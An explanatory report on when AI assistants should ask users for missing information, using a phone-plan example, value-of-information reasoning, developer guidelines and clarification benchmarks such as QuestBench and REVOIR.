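# When AI assistants ask users for missing information, and how to measure it

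## What it means for an assistant to ask for missing information

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks people give it in ordinary language. Today it usually runs on a large language model. People often leave out something the assistant needs to know. An information request is a question the assistant asks the user to get the missing information.

Suppose a user asks which of two phone plans is cheaper. Plan A costs $20 a month. Plan B costs $8 a month plus $0.10 for each minute of calls. The answer depends on how many minutes the user calls each month, which they haven't said. Plan B is cheaper below 120 minutes, the plans cost the same at 120, and plan A is cheaper above that. The assistant can respond in six ways.

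| Response | In this case |
|---|---|
| Silent assumption | "Plan A is cheaper." (The assistant has guessed 300 minutes and does not mention it.) |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming about 300 minutes a month, plan A is cheaper, at $20 against $38." |
| Conditional answer | "Plan B is cheaper if you call for less than 120 minutes a month, plan A if you call for more." |
| Looking it up | The assistant opens the user's last bill, finds 85 minutes and recommends plan B at $16.50. |
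| Asking | "Roughly how many minutes do you call in a month?" |
| Declining to answer | "I can't tell which is cheaper without knowing your usage." |

Some of these work well together, such as a conditional answer followed by the question. A silent assumption is the hardest for the user to catch, because the reply reads like one from an assistant that had been given the minutes.

Researchers classify responses to missing information in different ways. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave incomplete questions to deep research agents, systems that search over many steps and then write a long report. They sorted the behaviour into three groups: the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap, stated an assumption and went on, or asked. They label the first group "Unaware", though it would also include an agent that noticed the gap but gave no sign of it. *Knowing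 but Not Showing* (2026) groups asking with declining, because both make the uncertainty visible, and contrasts them with silently committing to one reading. A stated assumption doesn't fit neatly into that scheme, because it shows the guess but still commits to it.

### When a gap matters

A request is underspecified when it lacks information on which the right response depends. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by treating a problem as a set of variables, some with known values, and constraints that link them. One variable is the target, which the user wants to know. The problem is underspecified if more than one value of the target is consistent with the constraints and the known values. A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values would determine the target, whatever those values turn out to be. The size of the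 smallest sufficient set, *k*, measures how much information is missing.

For the phone plans, the target is the cheaper plan and the open variable is the monthly minutes. Both 50 and 300 minutes fit what the user wrote, but they make different plans cheaper, so the request is underspecified with *k* = 1. Suppose the user adds that they spend at least an hour on the phone every working day. The exact figure is still missing, but plan A is cheaper for every remaining value, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. The minutes are no longer a decisive gap, meaning missing information whose value affects the best answer. Very few of the facts an assistant lacks about a user are decisive for a given request.

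*LHAW* (2026) reaches nearly the same notion by experiment. It removes some information from a task and has agents attempt it. If they consistently fail, the missing information is classed as "outcome-critical". Otherwise, it is classed as divergent or benign, depending on the end states the agents reach.

Comparisons tend to produce the same few gaps:

- One option lacks a figure. The user pastes in plan A's price and only names plan B.
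- The figures do not match, because they come in different units or from different dates. Plan A's price is per month and plan B's per year, or plan B's comes from an old leaflet.
- The user's circumstances are unknown, as with the minutes.
- The weights on the criteria are unknown. The user asks for the "better" plan, and the cheaper one has worse coverage.
- The user does not name the alternative. "Is plan B a good deal?" depends on what they would otherwise pay.

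Mismatched dates are easy to miss. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a question that omits the year. Two years each have a plausible answer, and an ordinary model combines them into a wrong one. Users may also leave out how much each criterion matters to them. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, classify this as an "undetermined standard or preference". Their example is a request for the best smartwatches of 2023, where data about watches can't show what the user means by "best".

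Where the assistant should get missing information depends on what kind it is. Wen and colleagues argue that agents should separate uncertainty that further search can resolve from information that has to come from the user. If a price is missing or out of date, the assistant can usually search for it. The minutes may be on a bill the assistant can open; if not, only the user can supply them. The weights can come only from the user, who may not have settled on them yet.

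Two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, collected by Wen and colleagues, give some evidence of what people omit. The team picked out the cases where a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final wording contained information that the first had lacked. Of those 176, 45% added scope, such as a period or a population, 37% added precise terminology and 33% added preferences, with some overlap. The sample includes only three people and only conversations that had already gone wrong, so the figures describe what people leave out when they omit something, not how often they do. When the team then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions, losing scope or terminology clearly hurt the reports in most settings, while losing preferences did less damage. I expect that ordering to change for personal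 choices, where how much someone values each criterion can reverse the answer.

### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory information

Huang and colleagues separate underspecified requests from ambiguous ones. An ambiguous request has more than one reading, so it is unclear which problem the user means to pose. For example, "cheaper" could refer to the monthly bill or to the total over a two-year contract with a joining fee. An underspecified request poses a clear problem but lacks a fact needed to solve it. They argue that missing facts are harder to detect, because the wording of an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, whereas nothing in an underspecified request shows that a fact is absent. Users are also badly placed to help, since they rarely know what the model lacks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds that omissions are not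 random, since people often leave out what seems obvious to them.

Contradictory information is a third case. For example, a user says they hardly ever call anyone, then pastes in a bill showing 400 minutes of calls. In the formal scheme above, no assignment fits everything the user has supplied. Huang, Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the known facts are consistent, but a real assistant cannot assume that. It has to find out which statement is wrong. If it relies on one of them without telling the user, it makes another silent assumption.

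The literature does not follow these distinctions. For example, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle count a question about "the Giants", who could be a football or a baseball team, as underspecified. The term "clarifying question" also covers both requests to settle what the user meant and requests for a detail they left out.

### Questions that do something else

Assistants also ask questions that don't seek missing information. "Shall I switch you to plan B now?" is a request for permission, because the assistant knows what to do and is waiting for approval. "Would you like me to compare other carriers too?" offers further work after the answer is complete. "Aren't phone bills annoying?" only keeps the conversation going. A workable test for whether a question seeks missing information is whether any plausible reply would change the response to the current request.

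*Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) excludes offers of further information from its study. For example, a system might give a conference's submission deadline and then ask whether the user would like to know where the event will be held. Wording alone is a poor guide to whether a question asks for missing information. "Why are you changing plans?" sounds like small talk, but a user who is about to move abroad may need a different plan altogether.

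Three further terms are easy to confuse. Initiative means taking the next step in an exchange without being told to, such as asking or proposing. Autonomy is how far an AI system works without human input or approval. Human agency is a person's capacity to shape their future through their own choices and actions. An assistant that asks about minutes takes the initiative but gives up some autonomy because it waits for the user, while one that guesses silently keeps its autonomy. It is harder to say how either choice affects human agency, though *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* states the hope that clarification will make human judgment count for more as assistants grow more capable.

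### Where the idea comes from

Librarians worked on this problem long before programmers did. In a conversation they call the reference interview, a librarian works out what a reader needs before looking for it. *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer* (Goldin, 2026) traces the practice to 1876, when Samuel Swett Green argued that readers needed personal help as well as catalogues.

Taylor's classic 1968 paper, *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, draws on interviews with librarians and information specialists to describe four levels of need. A person starts with a vague dissatisfaction, forms a rambling description of it in their head, turns that into a clear statement, and finally recasts the statement to suit what they think the library can deliver. The librarian hears only the last version, the "compromised" need, and works backwards from it by finding out about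 the subject, the person's purpose and background, how the inquiry fits the library's files, and what sort of answer would be acceptable. Taylor thought purpose was probably the most critical of these, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they want it. In one case, a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* grew into work on a company proposal about commercial aviation. The evidence comes from librarians' own accounts, and Taylor noted that quantitative data did not exist.

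In computing, the standard reference is Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, from 1999. A mixed-initiative interface is one in which either the user or the program may take the next step. Horvitz lists twelve principles, among them using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while counting the cost of bothering the user needlessly. His test system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that they wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. Each option has an expected utility:

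*p* × (its value if the user wants the service) + (1 − *p*) × (its value if the user does not)

The system picks the option with the highest total. Asking a user who doesn't want help is usually less annoying than opening an unwanted appointment window, but asking a user who does want help is usually worse than just helping. The system should therefore ask when the probability that the user wants help falls between two thresholds, do nothing when it is below the lower one, and act when it is above the upper one. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work, so the system needs more confidence before it acts.

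LookOut's main question was whether the user wanted an appointment at all, which is closer to asking for a go-ahead than to asking for a missing fact. Deciding whether a missing fact is worth asking about takes a somewhat different calculation. The system could also avoid asking. If it could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user choose, much as a conditional answer does.

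Search researchers then found ways to measure clarification. In 2019, Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues released Qulac, a dataset of more than 10,000 question-and-answer pairs for 198 search topics. Two users might both type "dinosaur" but want different things, so crowd workers wrote clarifying questions for each topic and answers to suit each need. Asking one question, chosen by an idealised selector, improved the precision of the top search result by over 170%. A later dataset, MIMICS, added queries from real users and records of their clicks.

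*ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) describes ClariQ, a public challenge that separated when to ask from what to ask. Systems had to score each request from 1 to 4 for how much it needed clarification, and then choose a question. The organisers wanted systems to balance asking too many questions against giving irrelevant answers, and they asked users to rate whether a question felt natural as well as relevant. Their example of failure is a system that receives the request "Zurich zoo" and asks whether the user wants to know the number of elephants, which is a strange question in a conversation even though the guess is right.

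### How common underspecified requests are

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to test language models. Most of the queries came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The team had GPT-4o label each query, allowing more than one label. It marked 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and 2% as ambiguous.

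The 76% overstates how often an assistant needs to ask, because it includes open-ended requests such as "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?", which an assistant can answer decently without asking anything. The 18% is closer to the share of requests that are missing a needed detail, like the phone-plan question. Incomplete queries outnumber ambiguous ones by about ten to one, which is striking given how much of the early search work started from words with several meanings. Rates vary widely across other benchmarks. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle's classifier marked 16% of questions in one trivia set as underspecified and 53% in a set of multi-step questions, though it matched existing labels only 71% to 77% of the time.

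Malaviya and colleagues focused mainly on how such queries affect evaluation. If nobody knows who is asking "Is coffee good for you?", a judge comparing two replies has to invent a standard. They therefore added context in the form of follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." Three language models all classified 1,881 of the 3,580 queries as needing such context. The models generated the follow-up questions and sets of possible answers, and the team kept only questions that all three rated important. Human annotators checked a sample and rated about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. For each query, the team then fixed one consistent set of answers, in effect describing one imaginary user.

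They compared three pairs of models under three conditions: nobody saw the context, only the judges saw it, or both the models and the judges did. For GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash, the win rates moved like this, with ties making up the remainder:

| Who saw the context | Human judges: GPT-4o / Gemini | Model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Judges only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
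| Models and judges | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

Model judges reversed their preference between the same replies once they were told who was asking. Human judges reversed theirs only when the models writing the replies also had this information and could tailor the replies to it. The human figures rest on 100 queries per condition, so the initial gap between 40% and 49% could easily be due to chance.

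Context also increased agreement among judges. Among model judges, agreement rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, a statistically significant increase in every comparison. Among people, it rose by 3 to 9 points, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Both groups cited style or length less often as reasons for their judgments, and relevance and correctness more often.

The same method also shows what a model assumes about users when it has no information about them. Another model rated how well GPT-4o's default replies would suit different types of user. It rated them as better suited to people in Western cultural settings, on middle to high incomes, and in young or middle adulthood. Unstated assumptions may therefore fit some users consistently worse than others. Human ratings supported these results unevenly, correlating with the model's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for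 culture, but only 0.28 for income.

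## Deciding whether to ask, assume or answer conditionally

Whether an assistant should check a default assumption with the user depends on how likely the assumption is to be wrong, how much the user would lose if it were, and how much the question would bother them. Around 1960, statisticians worked out how to combine these factors to decide whether an experiment was worth running. The same calculation works for deciding whether to ask a user a question.

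### What the answer to a question is worth

The value of information is how much better the expected outcome becomes if the assistant knows the missing fact before choosing. Write *a* for the choice, *x* for the missing fact and U(*a*, *x*) for how well the choice turns out. Then:

value of information = E[max U(*a*, *x*)] − max E[U(*a*, *x*)]

Here E is the average over the possible values of *x*, weighted by their probabilities, and max selects the best *a*. The assistant learns *x* before choosing *a* in the term to the left of the minus sign, but must choose a single *a* for every *x* in the term to the right. The difference is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer it gets.

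In the earlier phone plan example, plan A costs $20 and plan B costs $8 plus $0.10 a minute. Suppose the user needs a plan for one month, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance they will make 40 minutes of calls and a 40% chance they will make 200. Plan B would cost $12 for 40 minutes or $28 for 200. The table covers this case and one in which the assistant is 95% sure of 40 minutes.

| | 60% chance of 40 minutes | 95% chance of 40 minutes |
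|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Plan B, on average | $18.40 | $12.80 |
| Cheaper plan each time, once the minutes are known | $15.20 | $12.40 |
| Value of the answer | $3.20 | $0.40 |

Picking the wrong plan costs the user $8 in either direction, so the answer to a question about usage is worth $8 times the probability of the less likely usage. If the question takes $0.50 worth of the user's time, the assistant should ask whenever that probability is above 6.25%. It should therefore ask when it is 60% sure that plan B is right, and recommend plan B straight away when it is 95% sure.

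Whether to ask depends on how much is at stake as well as how likely the assistant is to be right. On a 24-month contract, $0.40 a month adds up to $9.60, so the assistant that is 95% sure should ask after all.

These figures assume that users know their own minutes. Suppose one user in five misjudges their use and reports the wrong level. At 60%, the value of the answer halves to $1.60. At 95%, it drops to zero, because someone who reports heavy use is still more likely to be a light caller who has misjudged. The assistant would therefore recommend plan B whatever the reply.

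The assistant also only needs to know whether the user calls for more than 120 minutes a month, because nothing else about their usage affects the choice. "Do you call for more than two hours a month?" is therefore as useful as "How many minutes do you use?" and easier to answer.

### When a conditional answer does as well

The conditional answer "Plan B if you call for less than 120 minutes a month, otherwise plan A" gives the same $3.20 to a user who knows their usage, without making them wait for a second reply. The only downside is a slightly longer sentence to read. So a question has to beat the best reply available without asking, which is often much better than a guess. If reading the extra clause takes $0.05 of the user's time, a $0.50 question isn't worth asking even at 60%.

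A user who doesn't know their usage can't apply the condition or answer the question. Asking has some advantage here, because the assistant can then suggest where to find an old bill.

In *Act or Clarify* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues found that people make a similar trade-off. They showed 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bar had either four or eight drinks, split between two kinds such as cocktails and soft drinks. The customer either almost certainly preferred one kind or was equally likely to prefer either. Participants could list everything, list one kind, or ask what the customer wanted. When there were four drinks, uncertainty about the preference made participants more likely to list everything, but no more likely to ask. When there were eight, it made them more likely to ask.

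Their model of this behaviour uses expected regret, the average amount by which the best available reply falls short of what full information would allow. This is the same quantity as the value of information. In the bar scenario, a correct partial list scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a full list scores 1 minus the effort of giving it. Expected regret is then the smaller of the chance that a guess is wrong and the effort of listing everything. The fitted effort was 0.11 for four drinks and 0.32 for eight, and the modelled probability of asking passes one half when expected regret reaches 0.18. So people asked mainly when guessing was risky and the full list was long. The model predicted the rate of asking reasonably well, but it missed a bias towards whichever kind of drink the scene mentioned last.

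Conditional answers work poorly in three situations. One is when a request has many gaps. A single yes-or-no gap gives two cases, but five give 32, which is too many to expect a user to read. The assistant can shorten the list by dropping gaps that don't affect the result and stating an assumption for minor ones, but the list may still be too long.

Asking also makes sense for long tasks. Adding a sentence with an "if" takes little effort, but writing a separate market report or working program for each case multiplies the work. A detail missing at the start can also affect everything that follows, so a wrong guess can waste hours before anyone sees the result.

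Finally, an assistant that acts for the user may be unable to undo what it does. It can't sign a contract for "plan B below 120 minutes, otherwise plan A", so it has to pick one plan, and the user may be bound by it for two years.

In a second experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, people seemed inclined to ask whenever they were in any doubt, more or less regardless of how serious a mistake would be. In theory, they should ask much more when mistakes are serious. The 120 participants rated how likely they were to ask or act when told, for instance, to get a pot from a cabinet. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two cabinets instead of one, and didn't rise further with three. When a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, ratings were only about 4.5 points higher. Introducing some doubt raised ratings by 21 points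 when mistakes were serious and 19 when they were minor, so there is little sign that uncertainty mattered more when mistakes were serious.

### An agent that does the calculation

In a real request nobody supplies a list of possible usages with probabilities attached. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model make the estimates. Their agent, REVOIR, works through four steps at each turn:

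1. The model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores serve as probabilities.
2. It drafts a reply or plan and rates it against every hypothesis. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. It drafts questions, simulates how the user would answer each one under different hypotheses, updates the probabilities, and estimates how good its reply would then be.
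4. It asks if the best question, after subtracting the cost of reading and answering it, leads to a better expected result than acting now.

(The team uses "value of information" for the expected result after the answer, where this report uses it for the improvement over acting now. The decision is the same.)

One test of REVOIR used ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. It compared REVOIR mainly with two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty about what the user means, whether or not the reply would change the answer. In the phone example, such a method would ask for the exact number of minutes rather than ask a yes-or-no question about two hours. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the two methods answered about as correctly as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents rarely asked questions, and their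 answers were less correct.

The other test involved cooking in a simulated household for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR received example profiles of other users but no extra training, and it satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it hadn't seen before. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this setting satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, close to the result for an agent that always asked, while asking about an eleventh as many questions.

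The household result is impressive, but 44% of new users' preferences went unmet even though each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. Either the agent undervalued some questions, or it got the answers and failed to act on them.

REVOIR also accounts for users correcting replies, which earlier methods mostly ignored. Suppose the assistant says "Plan B, assuming about 40 minutes" and a correction costs the user $0.50, the same as answering a question. If the assumption has a 60% chance of being right, the user has to correct it 40% of the time, so stating it costs $0.20 on average, while asking first always costs $0.50. Stating the assumption is the better choice, provided a mistake can still be corrected. In the factual test with a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell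 once users could correct replies.

That result depends on the user noticing the mistake. The simulated user had access to the intended meaning and objected to any answer that didn't match it. A real user may not notice the mistake, especially if the assistant doesn't state the assumption behind it.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue questions whose answers are useful together. Suppose two people share plan B's minutes, each makes either 20 or 80 minutes of calls, and each has a 30% chance of 80. Plan A is cheaper only if both make 80. Learning one person's minutes never changes the recommendation, so a one-step calculation gives each question a value of zero. Learning both is worth $0.36 a month, or $8.64 over a two-year contract. Here the assistant can ask for the total, but related gaps may be harder to spot in a long task.

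### Asking only when the model could use the reply

A clarifying question is also pointless if the assistant can't use the reply. *What Is a Clarification* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) bases a rule on this. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a given assistant may be able to provide both names, only one or neither. The rule is that the assistant should ask if it can give several correct answers, answer if it can give only one, and decline if it can give none.

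CircleClar counts the answers a model can give to a question by first having the model list every plausible one. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should have only that answer, then tries to answer the new question several times. The answer stays on the list if the model keeps giving it. On 1,000 ambiguous questions with Qwen3-30B, this matched the reference lists much better than a single request for the list did (46% against 25%, on a score that penalizes both missed and wrongly included answers). With GPT-5.5 the gap was only 49% to 47%, so larger models can apparently produce much the same list without the extra steps.

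CircleClar was also the best method overall for choosing between asking, answering and declining. Describing the rule in the model's prompt brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask when ambiguity prevents an answer.

The rule ignores both probabilities and costs. In the phone plan example, the assistant would ask at 60%, 95% and 99.9%, because two answers remain possible each time. The rule is more useful as a first filter, because if every reading leads to the same answer, the value of information is zero and there's no need to estimate anything.

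Letting the model's knowledge decide can cause a more serious problem. Suppose a model knows only the 2016 film, and the user is thinking of the cartoon. Under the rule, the model should reply "Scarlett Johansson", but that reply silently assumes the wrong film. Adding "in the 2016 film" would fix this without a question. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out readings a model can recognize but not answer. Users would want a warning in those cases. An assistant that can search the web could also look up the film it doesn't know, which would change the count.

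### What developers ask for

AI companies have written their own versions of this trade-off. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024), OpenAI listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its models' default behaviours, which leaves open when a question is necessary. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) is more specific, telling the assistant to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against "the inconvenience of asking the user". This is close to the value-of-information rule in words.

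OpenAI also says the assistant should first try to fill the gap from context, files or the web. If that fails, it should usually "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and tell the user what further information would help. It should ask before answering only if the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear to attempt. OpenAI prefers that the assistant state an assumption the user can correct rather than ask a trivial question. OpenAI has since revised the document twice. The December 2025 and August 2026 entries in its *Model Release Notes* describe changes on teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, but mention none to the rules on asking.

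OpenAI's examples are less clear-cut than its principle. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant another one. Replying only "which Rochester?" counts as a violation. But if a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the assistant should ask which team, unless it remembers that the user follows one of them. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may be that most people who ask about Rochester mean the one in New York, while people who ask about the Giants are split between the baseball and football teams.

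For agents, OpenAI wants the assistant and user to agree on a scope before work starts, covering what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its assumptions in a single message, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks for corrections. This reduces interruptions. OpenAI warns that constant requests for confirmation could train users to approve everything automatically, which would make the confirmations useless as a safeguard.

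Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, and generally favours good judgment over strict rules, while acknowledging that rules are more predictable. It tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also says Claude is annoying when it "checks in or asks clarifying questions more than necessary for simple agentic tasks". Its list of things Claude shouldn't do includes actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm.

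OpenAI's rules are fairly clear about the phone plans. The assistant should first look for a bill. If it finds none, it should attempt an answer, because a wrong guess would cost the user only a few dollars. For example, it could give the 120-minute condition and invite the user to share their minutes. Only asking for the minutes would resemble the Rochester violation, while saying only "Plan A is cheaper" would resemble guessing a team.

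Anthropic's text is harder to apply because its instruction to ask concerns ambiguous requests and may not cover this one, which is underspecified. Claude is still supposed to consider the goal behind a request, and a user who wants to save money is poorly served by a guess that Claude doesn't disclose. The conditional answer is consistent with both companies' guidance.

The two companies' rules are more likely to diverge if the user says "Switch me to the cheaper plan" and the switch means a two-year contract. Under OpenAI's rules on side effects, the assistant should probably ask, since the wrong contract is a lasting cost that the user didn't agree to. Under Anthropic's, Claude has to judge whether this is a simple task that doesn't need a check-in or a commitment serious enough to need one. The wrong contract isn't a severe harm, but it could cost the user $192 over two years, so by the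 earlier calculation a $0.50 question is worth asking even at 95% confidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* gives developers a simpler instruction for unclear requests: ask up to three precise questions, or present two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. This is easy to follow, but it treats asking and answering conditionally as interchangeable, which is wrong when a two-year contract is involved.

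### When the probabilities and costs are unknown

One objection is that the numbers are invented. No assistant knows that a user has a 60% chance of calling for 40 minutes, or that a question costs them exactly $0.50, so the calculation could just make a guess look rigorous.

Rough probability estimates are often enough. In the one-month example, asking beats guessing when the probability is anywhere between about 6% and 94%, so an assistant that estimates 60% when the truth is 30% still makes the right choice. Mistakes near the edges of that range do little harm, because asking and guessing are almost equally good there. REVOIR's probabilities are only a language model's scores for a handful of hypotheses, but they were good enough to beat the alternatives in most comparisons. Those tests used simulated users, however, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name testing with real users as an important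 next step.

Overconfidence does more damage than underconfidence. If the assistant is 95% sure when it should be 60% sure, it skips a question worth $3.20 to save $0.50. An assistant that is too unsure wastes at most the $0.50. Worse, the calculation can't correct for a possibility the model leaves out, which effectively gets a probability of zero. Tang and colleagues report a version of this problem in CircleClar, which can't recover an answer that the model failed to list at the start. So when an assistant's estimates may be unreliable, it should lean towards asking or answering conditionally, at least for the first question or two.

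The burden of a question is harder to determine, and the experiments provide less evidence about it. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary it. They also point out that an overlong answer wastes time while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and that there is "no obvious common currency" for comparing the two. Users also value their time differently depending on their situation. Three questions may not bother someone choosing a plan on a quiet evening but might bother someone in a shop with a salesperson waiting.

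One reply is to let the user or developer set the penalty for asking. REVOIR does this crudely, with limits on the length of questions and answers. Messages within the limit carry no penalty, and longer ones are penalized progressively more. To test how much the setting matters, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied how much gain in correctness would justify one question or correction. REVOIR outperformed the other methods across most of the range. However, they picked its best length limits separately for each point on that range after seeing the results, whereas someone deploying it would have to choose the limits in advance.

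For serious actions, a fixed rule may work better than asking the user to put a value on interruptions. For example, the user can give an agent a spending limit and a list of actions that need approval. These rules still reflect a judgment about when an interruption is worthwhile, but the user makes it once and can see what it is.

For a simple comparison, the assistant can often answer conditionally instead of asking or assuming. The 120-minute threshold comes from the two price lists, so the assistant can state it without estimating how much the user calls. The user can then fill in their own minutes and decide whether finding an old bill is worth the trouble.

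## Building a test from incomplete requests and simulated users

To test whether an assistant asks for missing information when it should, researchers usually take a complete request with a known answer, remove something from it, and see what the assistant does. Ordinary conversations provide a less clear test because nobody has recorded what the user left out or which answer would have been right.

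### From a complete request to an incomplete one

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect complete tasks with known answers, and keep the ones the assistant can already do. Otherwise a failure may only mean that the task was too hard.
2. Remove a piece of information, or make it vaguer.
3. Check that the assistant fails without the information and succeeds once it has it back.
4. Add control items, which are requests that need no question, to catch unnecessary asking.
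5. Provide someone to answer the assistant's questions. This is usually a program, known as a simulated user.

For the phone plans, the complete request could be: "Plan A costs $20 a month. Plan B costs $8 a month plus $0.10 a minute. I make about 85 minutes of calls a month, mostly in the evening. Which is cheaper?" The answer is Plan B, at $16.50 a month. Removing different parts gives three more versions.

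| Version | What the user leaves out | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | Recommend plan B without asking |
| Decisive figure missing | The minutes | Ask for the minutes, or give the 120-minute condition |
| Irrelevant detail missing | "Mostly in the evening" | Recommend plan B without asking |
| Figure missing but findable | The minutes, but the assistant can open last month's bill | Open the bill and recommend plan B without asking |

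An assistant that asks about everything it hasn't been told gets the last two versions wrong. One that never asks or checks anything gets the second and fourth wrong, unless it makes a lucky guess.

The tester has to decide beforehand whether a conditional answer counts as correct. Here it should, because it serves the user about as well as a question would. To see whether the assistant will ask, the tester can change the task to "Sign me up for the cheaper plan", which forces the assistant to pick a plan.

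Lucky guesses can hide an assistant's failure to notice missing information. If the hidden figure is always 85 minutes, an assistant that always says "plan B" passes. Huang and colleagues, who formalized underspecified requests, found that guessing often worked in MediQ, an existing set of medical questions. A mid-sized model that saw only the opening information about each patient and couldn't ask for more still picked the right option 58% to 69% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% with the full case. Their remedy is to reuse each incomplete problem with every possible hidden answer. For the phone plans, the tester would run the second version once for a user who calls for 85 minutes and once for a user who calls for 300, so "plan B" would be right only half the time.

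Removing text from a request can also produce a poor test case. In one example from *LHAW*, removing the ages from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request to find all users, which is a different but complete task. In another, a request to centre the values in a spreadsheet horizontally becomes "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". An agent could tell from the odd wording that something was missing, without working out what the task needed. Somebody should read the shortened requests before using them.

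The datasets described below draw on logic, school maths, biology, medicine, office work, coding and web search. None of them consists of everyday comparisons with a price or the user's circumstances removed, but a tester who wants these can write them as described above.

### One missing fact, then several

The cleanest way to build such a test is to use problems where a computer can verify exactly what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives models problems that each lack a single fact and a list of possible questions to choose from, including the option "No questions needed".

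The logic problems are about the properties of an imaginary person, Alice. In a much simplified version, smart people are jittery, people who are both jittery and worried are pleasant, and pleasant people are worried. Given that Alice is smart, the task is to work out whether she is pleasant. The assistant should ask whether she is worried, because either reply determines the answer. The real problems involve 38 properties and 48 rules on average. To create one, a program works backwards from the final question to find sets of facts that would make the answer yes and sets that would make it no. It looks for two sets that differ in one fact, withholds that fact, and checks that the remaining facts don't already determine the answer.

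The goal in the planning problems is to find the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks when one fact about the starting position may be missing. In some, the shortest plan is the same whatever the missing fact is, so the model should choose "No questions needed". These are control items, like the phone request without "mostly in the evening". The maths problems come from a school-level set that people translated into equations. The team removed one quantity needed for the solution, along with any irrelevant figures.

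The full sets contain 1,150 logic problems, 7,500 planning problems and about 30,000 maths problems, though the team tested models on only 439 of the maths problems. The table shows how often four of the models chose a right question when given no worked examples.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in words | Maths in equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 91% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 85% | 97% |
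| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 91% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 87% | 97% |

A simple search program that looks ten steps deep gets nearly 100% on logic and 94% on planning, so the problems are solvable.

Weak reasoning doesn't fully explain the low scores. Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. On these problems, scores rose for planning (from 24% to 33% for GPT-4o, for example) but barely moved for logic. The filter was lenient for logic, though, because the answers were only true or false and a model had to solve just one of several completed versions of each problem. Models probably passed some of these problems by guessing.

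QuestBench tests whether a model can pick the right question from a list. It doesn't show whether the model would have thought of the question itself, or would have asked anything in an ordinary conversation. Only the planning set includes problems that need no question, so the logic and maths sets can't measure how often a model asks unnecessarily.

Those experiments ended in March 2025. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues extended the method to problems with up to four missing facts and tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their suite, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems from maths, logic, gene regulation, medicine and the game Twenty Questions. The models solved the extended maths problems so reliably that the team had to build a harder set.

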